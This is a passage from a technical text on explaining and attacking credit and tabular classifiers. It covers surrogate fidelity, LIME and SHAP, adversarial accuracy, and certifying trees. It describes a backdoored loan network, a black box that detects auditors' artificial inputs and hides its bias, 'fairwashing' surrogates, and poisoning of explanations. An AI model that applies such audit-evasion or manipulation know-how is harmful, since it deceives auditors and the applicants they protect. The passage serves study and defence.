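If a surrogate has a fidelity of 95%, its error rate on those inputs differs from the black box's by at most five points. If the black box has a clean accuracy of 80%, the surrogate's is between 75% and 85%. TREPAN's results give an example, in which "ordinary tree" means a tree that the C4.5 algorithm learned from the true outcomes, without a network.

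| Data set | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Difference (points) | Disagreement | Accuracy of ordinary tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 2.7 | 5.9% | 71.0% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 3.0 | 14.3% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 2.7 | 7.6% | 90.3% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 1.4 | 4.1% | 89.2% |

The actual differences are well below the limit because the surrogate is sometimes right where the network is wrong. A stretch of DNA either is a promoter (a place where the reading of a gene starts) or isn't, so when the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. The figures in the table imply that the network was right in about 8.7 of the 14.3 percentage points of disagreement and the tree in about 5.7. Replacing the network with the tree therefore loses only about 3 points of accuracy, but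 as an explanation, the tree describes the network wrongly for one sequence in seven.

The last column matters to anyone who wants a replacement. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees learned from the outcomes, by almost 11 points on the heart data, though the advantage on the promoter data was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees had an average of 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5's. Counting each part of a compound question separately raises TREPAN's figure to 36 and leaves C4.5's at 155. These results are from 1996, with networks of at most 40 hidden units, so the margins would probably differ today. But a good black box can still supply far more examples than the original file contains, which is why TREPAN's trees did better.

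All of this holds for inputs like those on which the analyst measured fidelity, but it doesn't carry over to inputs that someone has altered. The two models' error rates on altered inputs can differ by as much as their rate of disagreement on those inputs, which may be anything up to 100%.

Suppose two lenders use networks that give the same answers as the loan list on all five borrowers in the loan example. On these borrowers, the list is a surrogate with perfect fidelity for either network, and all three models have a clean accuracy of 80%. The first lender's network has a backdoor that approves anyone with a debt of exactly 7,777. None of the five has that debt, but if applicants may each change one feature, borrower C, whom the list always refuses, can get a loan. The network is then right only about D, so its adversarial accuracy is 20%, compared with 40% for the list. The second lender's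 network also uses tax payments and monthly repayments, and refuses anyone whose income or debt is inconsistent with them. A and B therefore can't get through by changing one number, and the network's adversarial accuracy is 80%. Replacing it with the list would halve that without changing the answer for any honest applicant.

The adversarial accuracies of two models differ by at most the share of people for whom at least one change within the attack budget makes the models disagree. That share is hard to calculate for a large network, because the analyst would have to check every possible change for every person. A lender that plans to replace its network should therefore attack both models on the same data with the same budget, rather than rely on the fidelity figure.

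The artificial inputs affect what the surrogate picks up. A generator that draws realistic debts will almost never draw 7,777, so the backdoor stays hidden. TREPAN draws features separately, which would often produce incomes that don't fit the taxes, so its tree might well include part of the second network's check. A surrogate can sometimes reveal trouble with unusual inputs. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, and it showed that the controller's actions depended on the cart's position, which physically makes no difference. The simulation had always started the cart from about the same place, and they concluded that the controller might fail if the cart started somewhere else.

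An analyst can also train the surrogate with shifted inputs in mind. She lists changes that seem plausible (incomes rise by 10%, or the share of young applicants doubles) and chooses the surrogate whose largest disagreement with the black box across these changes is smallest. The fidelity then holds for every change on the list, but not necessarily for changes she left out. A small tree that has to fit many situations will also usually fit the original inputs somewhat worse.

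### Surrogates for one prediction

If no small model imitates the network everywhere, one may still imitate it in the neighborhood of a single applicant. This is the idea behind LIME, the best-known local method, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. Let f be the black box and x the input whose prediction needs explaining. LIME generates variations z of x, runs f on each, and looks for the readable model g that minimizes

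Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

The squared term is the surrogate's error on a variation. The weight π(z) makes the error count less the farther z is from x. D is the distance between them, and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. With σ = 1, a variation at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.018. The term Ω(g) penalizes complexity. For texts, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity if g uses more than a fixed number of words, and to zero otherwise. The surrogate is a linear model, so the explanation is a short list of words or features with weights.

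The result depends on σ more than is desirable. Suppose a network follows the loan list exactly, and borrower B, with an income of 50 and a debt of 30, wants to know why it refused her. Everyone close to B also owes far more than 40% of their income, so with a small σ the best linear model is a constant "refuse" with a weight of zero on every feature. This is perfectly faithful but doesn't explain the refusal. A larger σ includes applicants with debts under 20, whom the network approves, so debt gets a weight. But a linear model can't reproduce the sudden jump at 40%, so the surrogate is less faithful.

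LIME can be very useful for finding crude flaws in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of new posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" comes from the headers and appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism group. Relying on such words is a good reason to distrust the model, and you couldn't detect it from the accuracy figure alone.

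They also acknowledge two limits. For images, LIME switches patches on and off, so it can't explain a model that labels a picture "retro" because the whole picture is sepia. And if the black box is highly nonlinear even near x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest using the artificial variations to estimate how faithful the surrogate is, and showing the user that estimate.

The other popular local method is SHAP. It divides the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction among the features, using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint profit. The features' contributions add up exactly to that difference. Like LIME, SHAP works by running the black box on altered versions of real inputs.

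### How much of the model is in the explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested explanations by trying to rebuild the black box from them. If an explanation describes the effect of every feature, adding up the effects it gives for a new person's feature values should produce roughly the black box's prediction. They tested four methods on 13 data sets, with four kinds of black box. Besides LIME and SHAP, they tested partial dependence plots (PDP), which show the average prediction if everyone had a given value of a feature, and accumulated local effects (ALE), which add up the effects of small changes near values that people actually have.

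Selbæk and Hammer report R², the share of the variation in the black box's predictions that the rebuilt version reproduces. A perfect match scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For the last column, they first use a regression to rescale each feature's curve.

| Method | R² from adding up the effects | R² after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
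| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

Even an R² of 0.8 leaves a typical error of about 45% of the spread in the black box's predictions (the square root of 0.2). LIME scores low mostly because its standard settings shrink all the weights, and rescaling corrects much of this. The ranking also depends on the data. When features are independent, the sum of the PDP curves is provably the best possible additive summary, and SHAP did very slightly worse on artificial data of this kind. SHAP did better than PDP on 12 of the 13 real data sets, where features are related. Selbæk and Hammer left out a further data set because PDP failed so badly on it for one kind of black box that it dominated the averages, so the PDP figure is somewhat flattering.

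They conclude that an accurate black box with explanations compares well with a readable model, which goes against Rudin's advice. In predicting the true outcomes, SHAP's effects alone reached an average AUC of 0.895, close to the 0.900 of an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes, and the black boxes reached 0.917. This is a fair argument about averages, but most of what the explanations leave out is the way features act in combination. If the network rejects an applicant because of a combination, the explanation omits the actual reason. An additive model can't use combinations, so it has no hidden reasons of this kind.

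Auditors who want to grade explanations should also choose their measure carefully. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether common quality scores dropped. The infidelity score usually improved after they shuffled an explanation's curves, so it is unreliable as a measure of quality. Two other scores, which favor explanations that concentrate on few features, also improved most of the time when explanations were damaged.

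### Black boxes that recognize artificial inputs

The black boxes in that experiment were honest. A company that wants to hide something can build one that isn't, and here the attacker is the owner of the model and the target is the auditor. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) describes the design. Let f be a biased model, for instance one that refuses everyone from a certain district, and ψ an innocent one that considers only debt. The company uses

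e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real application, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Real applicants get the biased answers, but LIME and SHAP mostly run e on artificial variations, so they get ψ's answers and produce an explanation about debt. Volkswagen's diesel cars worked on the same principle, with software that recognized emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them.

The design depends on telling real inputs from artificial variations, which is feasible because the variations are often combinations that no real record contains. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) uses an ordinary random forest to distinguish them. *SHLIME* (2025), which proposes a defence, plots COMPAS records and LIME's variations of them in a simplified space to show that the two can be told apart.

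LIME's own check doesn't help here, because the surrogate matches e very well on the artificial variations, so the faithfulness figure that Ribeiro and colleagues recommend would be high. An auditor has to measure fidelity on real applications, and overall fidelity still isn't enough. Suppose the district has 10% of all applicants, ψ would approve 70% of the applicants there, and e follows ψ everywhere else. A surrogate that copies ψ then disagrees with e on only 7% of all real applicants, which gives it an overall fidelity of 93%, but its fidelity within the district is 30%.

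The auditor could also make the artificial inputs more realistic, so that the company's detector fails more often. Drawing them from clusters, as Bastani and colleagues do for a different reason, makes them somewhat more realistic. Training the surrogate for the worst of several shifts helps less, because e can still treat all the shifted inputs as artificial. If the auditor can get the real decisions together with the applicants' districts, she can discover that something is wrong by comparing approval rates, without needing an explanation.

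Outsiders can also interfere with explanations. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) studies the advice that tells a rejected applicant which change would have got her the loan. By adding records to the training data, an attacker can make the advice call for a larger change, so that applicant A might have to bring her debt down to 12 instead of 13.6. The advice is still true, since the poisoned model does require 12, so comparing the explanation with the model would reveal nothing wrong. Artelt and colleagues also note that earlier poisoning attacks on PDP and SHAP assumed an attacker who could alter possibly every training record, which is rarely realistic.

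### Surrogates selected to look fair

A company can mislead an auditor without changing its black box. Many small models usually imitate a black box about equally well but can differ in how they treat groups of people, so the company can present the one that looks fairest. *Fairwashing* (2019) names this practice and defines the task as finding a readable surrogate that scores higher than the black box on some measure of fairness. Its algorithm, LaundryML, enumerates candidate surrogates to find one. A company can do the same for a single decision by looking for a respectable reason that fits it.

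High fidelity doesn't rule this out. Suppose that of 1,000 applicants, 800 are men and 200 are women. The network approves 480 of the men (60%) and 80 of the women (40%), a gap of 20 points. A surrogate that approves 40 of the women the network refuses, but otherwise gives the same answers, approves 60% of both groups. It shows no gap, yet its fidelity is 96%. With a smaller group, fewer disagreements would be enough to hide the same gap. Reporting fidelity separately for each group would expose this surrogate, because it agrees with the network about all of the men but only 80% of the women.

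This undermines one of the original reasons for extracting surrogates. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) recommends extracted trees for checking whether a model depends on "prejudiced features", and argues that a good approximation reflects the statistical properties of the original. That is reasonable when the analyst picks the tree herself and wants the truth. But even an honest analyst can be misled, as ProPublica may have been when its linear model suggested that COMPAS depended on race.

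In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that a surrogate chosen to make a black box look fair can still work on new cases. A surrogate that a company had fitted to one group of people, such as those suing it, also worked as an excuse for later decisions about other people. It could even excuse the decisions of other black boxes whose predictions had not been used to make it. They conclude that fairwashing will be difficult to detect in practice.

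They suggest measuring the risk instead, by calculating the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates. In the example, a surrogate with 96% fidelity could also refuse 40 *more* women than the network does, which would make the gap 40 points. If a surrogate may disagree with the network about any 40 people, the range runs from 0 to 40 points, and the auditor learns almost nothing about fairness from seeing one surrogate. The range for short rule lists would be narrower, since a short list can't single out 40 arbitrary women. An auditor who knows the range can at least tell whether the company's choice of surrogate could have changed the apparent unfairness much.

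If the surrogate replaces the network, the bank can't show the auditor one model while using another. A rule list that approves 60% of women in an audit will approve 60% of similar women when it makes the actual decisions. But the bank also takes on the rule list's weaknesses.

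## Changing the input to a linear model, a rule list or a tree

A bank that replaces its neural network with a readable model can at least calculate how easy the new model is to fool. In a linear model, a rule list or a single tree, the smallest change that flips a prediction follows directly from the weights or thresholds, so the bank doesn't have to try out attacks to find it. This section assumes that the attacker knows the whole model, the worst case for the bank.

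### Linear scores

A linear model with d features computes the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b,

where each x is a feature, each w is its weight and b is a constant. It approves the applicant if s is above zero. Say the attacker may move every feature by up to e in either direction. (This makes sense only if the bank has put the features on a common scale. Otherwise e would mean one thing for income and another for late payments.) Moving one feature by e changes the score by e times its weight. An attacker who wants a lower score therefore lowers the features with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, which moves the score by

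e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

No other change within the budget moves the score further. If an applicant's score is farther from zero than this change can move it, the bank has a certificate that no change within the budget can flip her prediction.

For example, an applicant might score 0.7 under two linear models with three features each, one with concentrated weights of 3.5, 0 and 0, and the other with even weights of 3.5/3, or about 1.17. The absolute weights add up to 3.5 in both models, so an attacker who can change every feature by up to e can flip either answer once e passes 0.2. An attacker who can change only one feature must change it by more than 0.2 to flip the concentrated model's answer, but by more than 0.6 to flip the even model's.

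| What the attacker may do | Concentrated weights flip once e passes | Even weights flip once e passes |
|---|---|---|
| Move every feature by up to e | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Move one feature by up to e | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Move the whole input a straight-line distance e | 0.2 | 0.35 |

(The straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Research on images often uses it.)

A sparse model relies on few features, which makes it easier to manipulate for an attacker who can alter only a few inputs. Most loan applicants are more like this attacker than like one who can slightly change every number on the form.

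*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) argues in favor of sparsity. It shows that maximizing a linear model's accuracy when every feature may move a little leads to sparse weights, and infers that very sparse weights are relatively robust. In the example above the sparse model only ties, so zeros aren't enough by themselves. They help when some features are more useful than others. Suppose that borrowers who repay and borrowers who default typically differ by 2 units in one feature and by 1 unit in another. A model that uses only the stronger feature, with a weight of 1 and a threshold halfway between the groups, puts the typical borrower 1 unit from the threshold, so her answer flips once e passes 1. Adding the weaker feature with the same weight puts her 1.5 units from the threshold, but the attacker can now move the score by 2e, so the answer flips once e passes 0.75.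 The bank should therefore drop the weaker feature if every feature may move, and keep it if only one may, since a single change would then have to exceed 1.5 instead of 1.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) use a general version of this reasoning in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*. Earlier work had proved that, under mild assumptions, training a linear model to withstand the worst shift of its training data is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights. The right penalty depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. If the attacker can change every feature a little, the right penalty is on the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to set many weights to zero. If only the total change is limited, the attacker does best to change only the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the right penalty is on that weight,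 which tends to make the weights equal in size.

They tested this on spam, using the presence or absence of 200 words, and on malicious PDF files, using 114 keyword counts. Each classifier learned from 500 examples and then faced an attacker who changed more and more words or keywords. The classifier with the penalty on the largest weight lost accuracy most slowly. A penalty that mixes the two was reasonably secure and produced much sparser weights, so a bank doesn't have to choose between security and sparsity.

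The PDF experiment also shows that the direction in which an attacker can change the input matters. Removing a keyword can break a malicious file, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords. Large weights therefore did no harm if an attacker could exploit them only by removing keywords. The compromise classifier was more secure than a standard one on these files, although its weights were less even overall.

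The same calculation works for a generalized additive model, with curves in place of weights. For each feature, the attacker finds how far the curve falls within e of the applicant's value, then adds up these drops. One applicant's decision may therefore be much easier to flip than another's, even if their scores are the same. Exaggerating income by a thousand helps only where the income curve is steep. An Explainable Boosting Machine builds its curves from small trees, so they change in steps, and even a tiny change in a feature has the full effect of a step if it crosses one. Terms for pairs of features make the calculation longer because the attacker has to consider both features together.

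### Boxes and the loan list

A tree has no weights, but its structure makes the smallest successful change just as easy to find. Each question compares a feature with a threshold, so the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with an interval for each feature (income between 30 and 50, say, and at most one late payment). To move an applicant into a box, the attacker moves each feature that lies outside its interval to the nearest end. If the budget limits how many features may change, the size of the change is the number of features moved. If every feature may move by up to e, the size is the largest distance any feature has to move. The smallest successful change is the smallest one that reaches a leaf with the other answer. In a tree with 16 leaves, finding it takes at most 15 short calculations.

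The loan list compares debt with income, so some of its boxes have a slanted side, but the method still works. Suppose applicants may alter every number on the form by the same percentage. Borrower A gets approved at 4.9%, B at 20%, and C at 67%, when three late payments can become one. D is approved anyway and repaid, and E is approved anyway and defaulted. If applicants cheat only to get approved, the adversarial accuracy of the list is therefore

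- 80% for budgets below 4.9%,
- 60% from there to 20%,
- 40% from there to 67%,
- 20% for anything larger.

With the loan list, it is easier to get someone refused than approved. One false entry can get anyone refused, because a reported income below 30 triggers rule 1 whatever else is on the form. To be approved, an applicant has to get past all three rules, which takes one change for A or B and two for C. The difference arises because any single bad fact is grounds for refusal. If the list opened with "if the applicant owns a home, approve", one false entry could get anyone approved.

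A false entry can get an applicant refused. No applicant would falsify a form for that purpose, but a dishonest competitor might, and a clerk could do it by accident with a typo. Rudin points out in favor of the short list that it has few entries to get wrong, but each of them can decide the outcome.

### How far one change lowers accuracy

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove that this weakness is common to rule lists. Their theorem concerns data with yes/no features and outcomes. In terms of loans, it covers lists whose first rule refuses and in which every rule gives the majority outcome among the records it catches. If each rule has a single condition, an attacker who may change one feature per record raises the error by at least

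(n₊ − n̄₊) / n.

Here n is the number of records, n₊ is the number of borrowers who repaid, and n̄₊ is the number of those borrowers the list refuses before its first approving rule. If rules can have up to l conditions and the first approving rule is in position I, the attacker may need up to l + I − 1 changes. For example, with two conditions per rule and the first approving rule in third position, the attacker may need up to four changes.

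The proof concerns the people who get past the opening refusals. The attacker can get any repayer among them refused by triggering the first rule, and any defaulter among them approved by meeting the condition of the first approving rule, so under attack the list is wrong about all of them. Without an attack, each approving rule is right about all its repayers, and each refusing rule is right about its defaulters, who are at least as numerous as its repayers. The attack therefore eliminates at least one correct answer for every repayer in this group.

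Suppose 500 of 1,000 borrowers repaid, and the opening rules refuse 50 of those. One change per record then raises the error by at least 45 percentage points. The bound is small only if few borrowers repaid or the opening rules already refuse most of those who did. Hsu and colleagues conclude that a rule list can have a low error under attack only if the outcomes are very unbalanced, and that balanced data are unlikely to permit robust models. If nearly everyone defaults, a lender could refuse all applicants, which would be accurate and impossible to evade, but the lender would make no loans.

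The theorem's bound can be far below the actual damage, as the five borrowers show. With the three rules of the loan list written as yes/no features (low income, high debt, many late payments), the bound is one in five, or 20 points, because only D repaid and no rule refuses D. The actual damage is 60 points. One change gets A and B approved and D refused, and the list, which was already wrong about E, is then right only about C. The bound leaves out A and B, the borrowers a lender worries about, because rule 2 refuses them before the list reaches its approving line. For any list like this one, in which only the last line approves, the theorem counts only good borrowers who are pushed into refusal. It gives no lower limit on how many bad borrowers can get a loan by lying.

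Hsu and colleagues also attacked decision trees on COMPAS data, a credit-default data set and credit-risk data from Fair Isaac (FICO). For each data set, they listed the near-optimal trees, within a tolerance of 0.01, that ask at most four questions in a row. They then attacked each tree separately by flipping one yes/no feature per record. The error rose by at least 60 percentage points for every tree except one on the credit-default data, which the attack did not affect. A tree that classified 70% of people correctly would classify at most 10% correctly after a 60-point rise in error.

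The penalty on each extra leaf explains much of this. If both answers to a question lead directly to decisions, an optimal tree makes those decisions different, because otherwise removing the question would save a leaf without changing any prediction. Anyone who reaches such a question can therefore get the opposite decision by changing the one feature it tests. Near-optimal trees may contain superfluous questions, but only a few.

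Hsu and colleagues attacked no black box for comparison with the trees, so their results don't show that readable models are easier to fool. Flipping one feature is a large change when the feature stands for something like "more than three prior offenses", since it may turn a person with none into a person with ten. A forest or a neural network trained on the same columns might do just as badly. Some flips may also produce impossible records. If the data have separate columns for "more than one prior" and "more than three priors", changing only one of them can produce someone with more than three priors but not more than one. An attack that ruled out such records would succeed less often against both trees and black boxes.

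The 60 points also include changes in both directions. Attackers who only want approval can spoil only correct refusals. If 30% of applicants default, they can lower accuracy by at most 30 points, whatever model the lender uses. So the test says more about how unstable the trees' answers are than about how much money a lender would lose to dishonest applicants. (The lender can train a tree to withstand such changes, or switch to another near-optimal tree after an attack.)

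### Why more regularized models can be harder to evade

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, seem to have found the opposite: simpler models resist evasion better. For each of several models, they compared a simpler, strongly *regularized* version with a more complex, weakly regularized one. Regularization is a penalty during training that discourages large weights. For a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a boundary with a wide margin between the classes, the weight on training errors relative to this penalty was 0.01 in the simpler version and 100 in the more complex one. For a neural network, the penalty on the weights was 0.01 in the simpler version and zero in the other.

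One experiment used images of handwritten eights and nines, each with 784 pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. Each model learned from 5,900 images, and the attacker altered 1,000 others, keeping each within a given straight-line distance of the original. At a distance of 1, an attacker who spreads the change evenly alters each pixel by about 0.036. The other experiment used Android apps, which the models classified as malicious or harmless from 5,000 yes/no features. The attacker took 1,000 malicious apps and could add up to 30 features to each, but could not remove any, since that might stop the app from working.

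Demontis and colleagues ran both experiments with linear SVMs, SVMs with curved boundaries, logistic regression, ridge regression and neural networks. For all five, the strongly regularized version was harder to evade in both. At a distance of 1 for the digits and five added features for the apps, all the p-values were below 0.01. With ten repetitions and the test they used, a p-value that low requires the strongly regularized version to be harder to evade in all ten. But a p-value doesn't measure how large a difference is, so a bank shouldn't conclude from these figures that regularization makes a model safe.

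The explanation is similar to the one for linear scores. To a first approximation, a small change to the input can increase a model's loss by at most the size of the change times the size of the model's *input gradient*, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the input changes. Regularized models tend to have smaller gradients. Regularization helps because the penalty leads training to a different boundary, which may misclassify a few more training examples but is farther from typical inputs. Shrinking the weights alone would not help, because halving all of a linear model's weights and its constant halves both the score and the attacker's influence on it, so exactly the same changes flip the answer.

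This is compatible with Hsu and colleagues' result. They compared the same tree before and after an attack, whereas Demontis and colleagues compared two versions of a model under the same attack. A strongly regularized model could lose 60 points and still do better than a weakly regularized one. Simplicity also differs between the two papers. A penalty on each leaf makes a tree rely on a few questions. A penalty on squared weights, which the standard SVM uses, tends to spread the weight over many features, like the even weights in the example with a score of 0.7. This makes the model harder to evade with a few changes but not easier to read, because a reader would still have to go through 784 pixel weights.

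Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing complexity across learning algorithms. The weakly regularized logistic model had the largest gradients in the digit experiment but was not the easiest to evade. They also report that nonlinear models tended to be less vulnerable than linear ones. This is some evidence against the idea that readable models are harder to fool, but their attack is more reliable against linear models. It follows the gradient, which leads to the best change for a linear model but can get stuck at a change that is only better than similar ones for a nonlinear model. They started each attack on a nonlinear model from two points to reduce this problem, but some of the apparent robustness may still come from attacks that failed to find the best change.

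### Forests, boosted trees and foundation models

The exact calculation for a single tree becomes impractical when a model combines many trees, because an input ends up in one leaf of every tree and the attacker has to consider the combinations. Thirty trees with eight leaves each have 8³⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁷, although many are contradictory and can't occur. In their main experiments, Hsu and colleagues avoided trying every combination by using an attack on tree ensembles that Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph published in 2016. But to find single changes that would fool several separate trees at once, they had to search all the joint regions, which took so long that they stopped at ten trees.

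In the digit experiment, Demontis and colleagues attacked random forests indirectly, because a forest has no gradient to follow. They altered images to fool another model, then gave them to the forest. Quite small changes were enough. One tree classified an image as an eight if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which no person would notice, and changed the tree's classification. The learning algorithm had picked the threshold from the values in the training data. If a pixel is almost always black for one digit and white for the other, a threshold picked this way can be very close to black. A threshold of 0.5 would then separate the same training images and be much harder to cross.

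A reader could spot a threshold like that in a single tree, but not in a forest of 30. The forests were much more robust in the experiment with apps. An attack on a digit changes almost every pixel, so it is likely to cross some threshold on every path. An attack on an app adds only a few features, so it probably leaves many of the trees unaffected. The robustness of the same algorithm can therefore depend on how much the attacker is allowed to change.

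Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked all their models with the same budget, on credit applications, phishing addresses and intensive care records. The models included boosted trees, random forests, several neural networks for tables and two tabular foundation models. The attack first follows the gradient and then, for inputs the model still classifies correctly, tries many variations and keeps the promising ones. Altered inputs had to respect known constraints, such as that a salary can't be negative. The table below shows the percentage of positive cases (such as phishing addresses) that some of the models recognized before and after the attack.

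| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| TabNet (neural network) | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
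| TabICL (foundation model) | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |

The best black boxes for tables are not robust either. XGBoost lost 81 points on phishing, more than the 60-point minimum for the small trees, but the budgets and measures are too different to rank the two. Performance on unaltered inputs did not predict robustness. STG and TabNet started within about two points of each other on all three data sets, but under attack STG still recognized more than half the positive cases and TabNet fewer than one in ten. Foundation models are more accurate than XGBoost but not consistently more robust. They were roughly level with it on credit, better on phishing and slightly worse in intensive care.

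These percentages leave out false alarms, so a model that labels nearly everything positive could score well. Djilani and colleagues also gave the foundation models at most 10,000 examples to learn from, although the credit data contain more than a million. Most importantly, they didn't test a linear model, a single tree or a rule list. Their results show that replacing a rule list for loans with a black box doesn't reliably protect against evasion, but they don't show how the rule list would have ranked against the models tested.

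*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares the foundation model TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 data sets, and its results look more encouraging. TabPFN had a higher average score than XGBoost on unaltered data (0.854 against 0.828) and under eight kinds of manipulation, where it led by 0.014 to 0.046. For one of the eight, the difference could easily be due to chance. But these are averages, and two of the manipulations are forms of poisoning. A model can score well on average and still be easy to fool for someone who looks for a change that flips a particular decision. This comparison doesn't include a readable model either.

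The figures for black boxes also depend on how hard the attacker tries. TabICL recognized 82.9% of the phishing addresses when Djilani and colleagues used only the gradient-based part of their attack, but 20.2% when they added the search. Running the search for 200 rounds instead of 50 cut the percentage by more than half for both foundation models on the same data. XGBoost and random forests have no gradients, so only the search works on them, and a method designed for tree ensembles might well find more successful attacks. A short tree added to this comparison would be at a disadvantage, because its exact adversarial accuracy is calculated against the best possible attack.

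## Making small trees robust, and proving it

The calculation that finds the smallest lie on a loan form that would change the decision can also prove that some decisions are safe. Such a proof, called a certificate, holds no matter how clever the attacker is.

### Checking every endpoint an applicant can reach

To look for a certificate, the lender replaces each number on the form with the range of values the applicant could report and follows the ranges through the rules. At each threshold, the lender follows one branch if the whole range lies on one side and both branches if the range crosses it. The decision has a certificate if every endpoint reached gives the same answer.

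Take the five borrowers from the loan example, who may now change every number by up to 5%. (Late payments stay fixed under this budget, since 5% of three payments is less than one payment.)

| Borrower | Income they can report | Debt as a share of income | Endpoints within reach | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32.3 to 35.7 | 39.9% to 48.8% | refuse (rule 2), approve | no |
| B | 47.5 to 52.5 | 54.3% to 66.3% | refuse (rule 2) | yes |
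| C | 19 to 21 | doesn't matter | refuse (rule 1) | yes |
| D | 57 to 63 | 18.1% to 22.1% | approve | yes |
| E | 39.9 to 44.1 | 17.2% to 21.1% | approve | yes |

Four of the five decisions have certificates, but E defaulted, so the certified decision on E is wrong. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) calls a model *stable* on an input if no change within the budget alters its answer, and *robust* if the answer is also correct. The list is robust on three of the five inputs, B, C and D, so its adversarial accuracy under this budget is 60%.

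Checking a single tree is as quick as searching for the smallest successful lie. Calzavara and colleagues calculated every region of possible inputs in which a tree's answer can change, so their check covers every possible applicant. This took less than a second even for trees 15 questions deep.

Forests are harder to certify than single trees. Suppose three trees vote on an applicant with an income of 34, and all three refuse her. The first would refuse her whatever income she reported, the second would approve her if she reported more than 35, and the third would approve her if she reported less than 33. She needs two votes, and no single income would win over both the second and third trees, so the refusal is safe. But a lender who checks each tree separately finds two trees whose votes could change, and can't certify the refusal. To settle such cases, the lender has to go through combinations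 of leaves, just as an attacker would. This problem is NP-hard for tree ensembles and for ordinary neural networks, though it is still possible to certify some inputs to large models.

### Would the result survive a different test file?

A certificate covers one applicant, and an adversarial accuracy figure covers only the applicants in the test file. Suppose the file contains a borrower with an income of 50 and a debt of 23, which is 46% of income. By changing both numbers by 5%, she can get the ratio down to 41.6%, so the loan list still refuses her. A borrower with the same income and a debt of 22 could get his ratio down to 39.8% and receive a loan. The list would therefore look less robust if the file contained him instead of her, even though the two borrowers are nearly identical.

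To illustrate the problem, Calzavara and colleagues use a tree of three questions and two test sets of ten points each. The points in one set lie close to those in the other. The tree's clean accuracy is 90% on both sets, but its adversarial accuracy is 70% on one and 40% on the other.

They propose a stricter measure, *resilience*. A model is resilient on an input if it is robust on that input and stable on every nearby input, including inputs that aren't in the file. In their illustration, resilience is 40% on both test sets. The lender can calculate it for a single tree by finding the regions where the tree's answer can change and checking whether each borrower's neighborhood overlaps them. Somebody has to choose the size of the neighborhood, and larger neighborhoods give lower resilience.

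A tree's resilience can be much lower than its adversarial accuracy. One ordinary tree, trained on sensor readings from electric motors, had a clean accuracy of 100%. When an attacker could change one feature by up to 20% of its range, its adversarial accuracy was still 93.3%. But its resilience, with a neighborhood of 3% of each feature's range, was only about 40%. Calzavara and colleagues showed that this measure wasn't too pessimistic by replacing the test records at random with nearby ones 100 times. For about 60% of the records, they found a version on which an attack succeeded.

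### Choosing a threshold with the attacker in mind

The usual algorithm for learning a tree picks each threshold so that it separates the training records as well as possible. It doesn't care how close the records are to the threshold. Suppose ten past borrowers had these debts, as percentages of income:

- repaid: 20, 25, 30, 38, 39
- defaulted: 41, 42, 43, 44, 60

The ordinary algorithm puts the limit at 40%, which separates them perfectly. In this example, an attacker can misreport the percentage by up to five points in either direction.

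| Limit | Right without an attack | Borrowers within five points of the limit | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 of 10 | 38, 39, 41, 42, 43, 44 | 4 of 10 |
| 35.5% | 8 of 10 | 38, 39 | 8 of 10 |

With a limit of 35.5%, the lender wrongly refuses the borrowers at 38% and 39%, but an attacker can't cause any more errors, because the borrower at 30% can get no higher than 35% and the one at 41% can get no lower than 36%. A robust training algorithm finds this limit by treating every record near a threshold as if the attacker had already moved it to the worse side.

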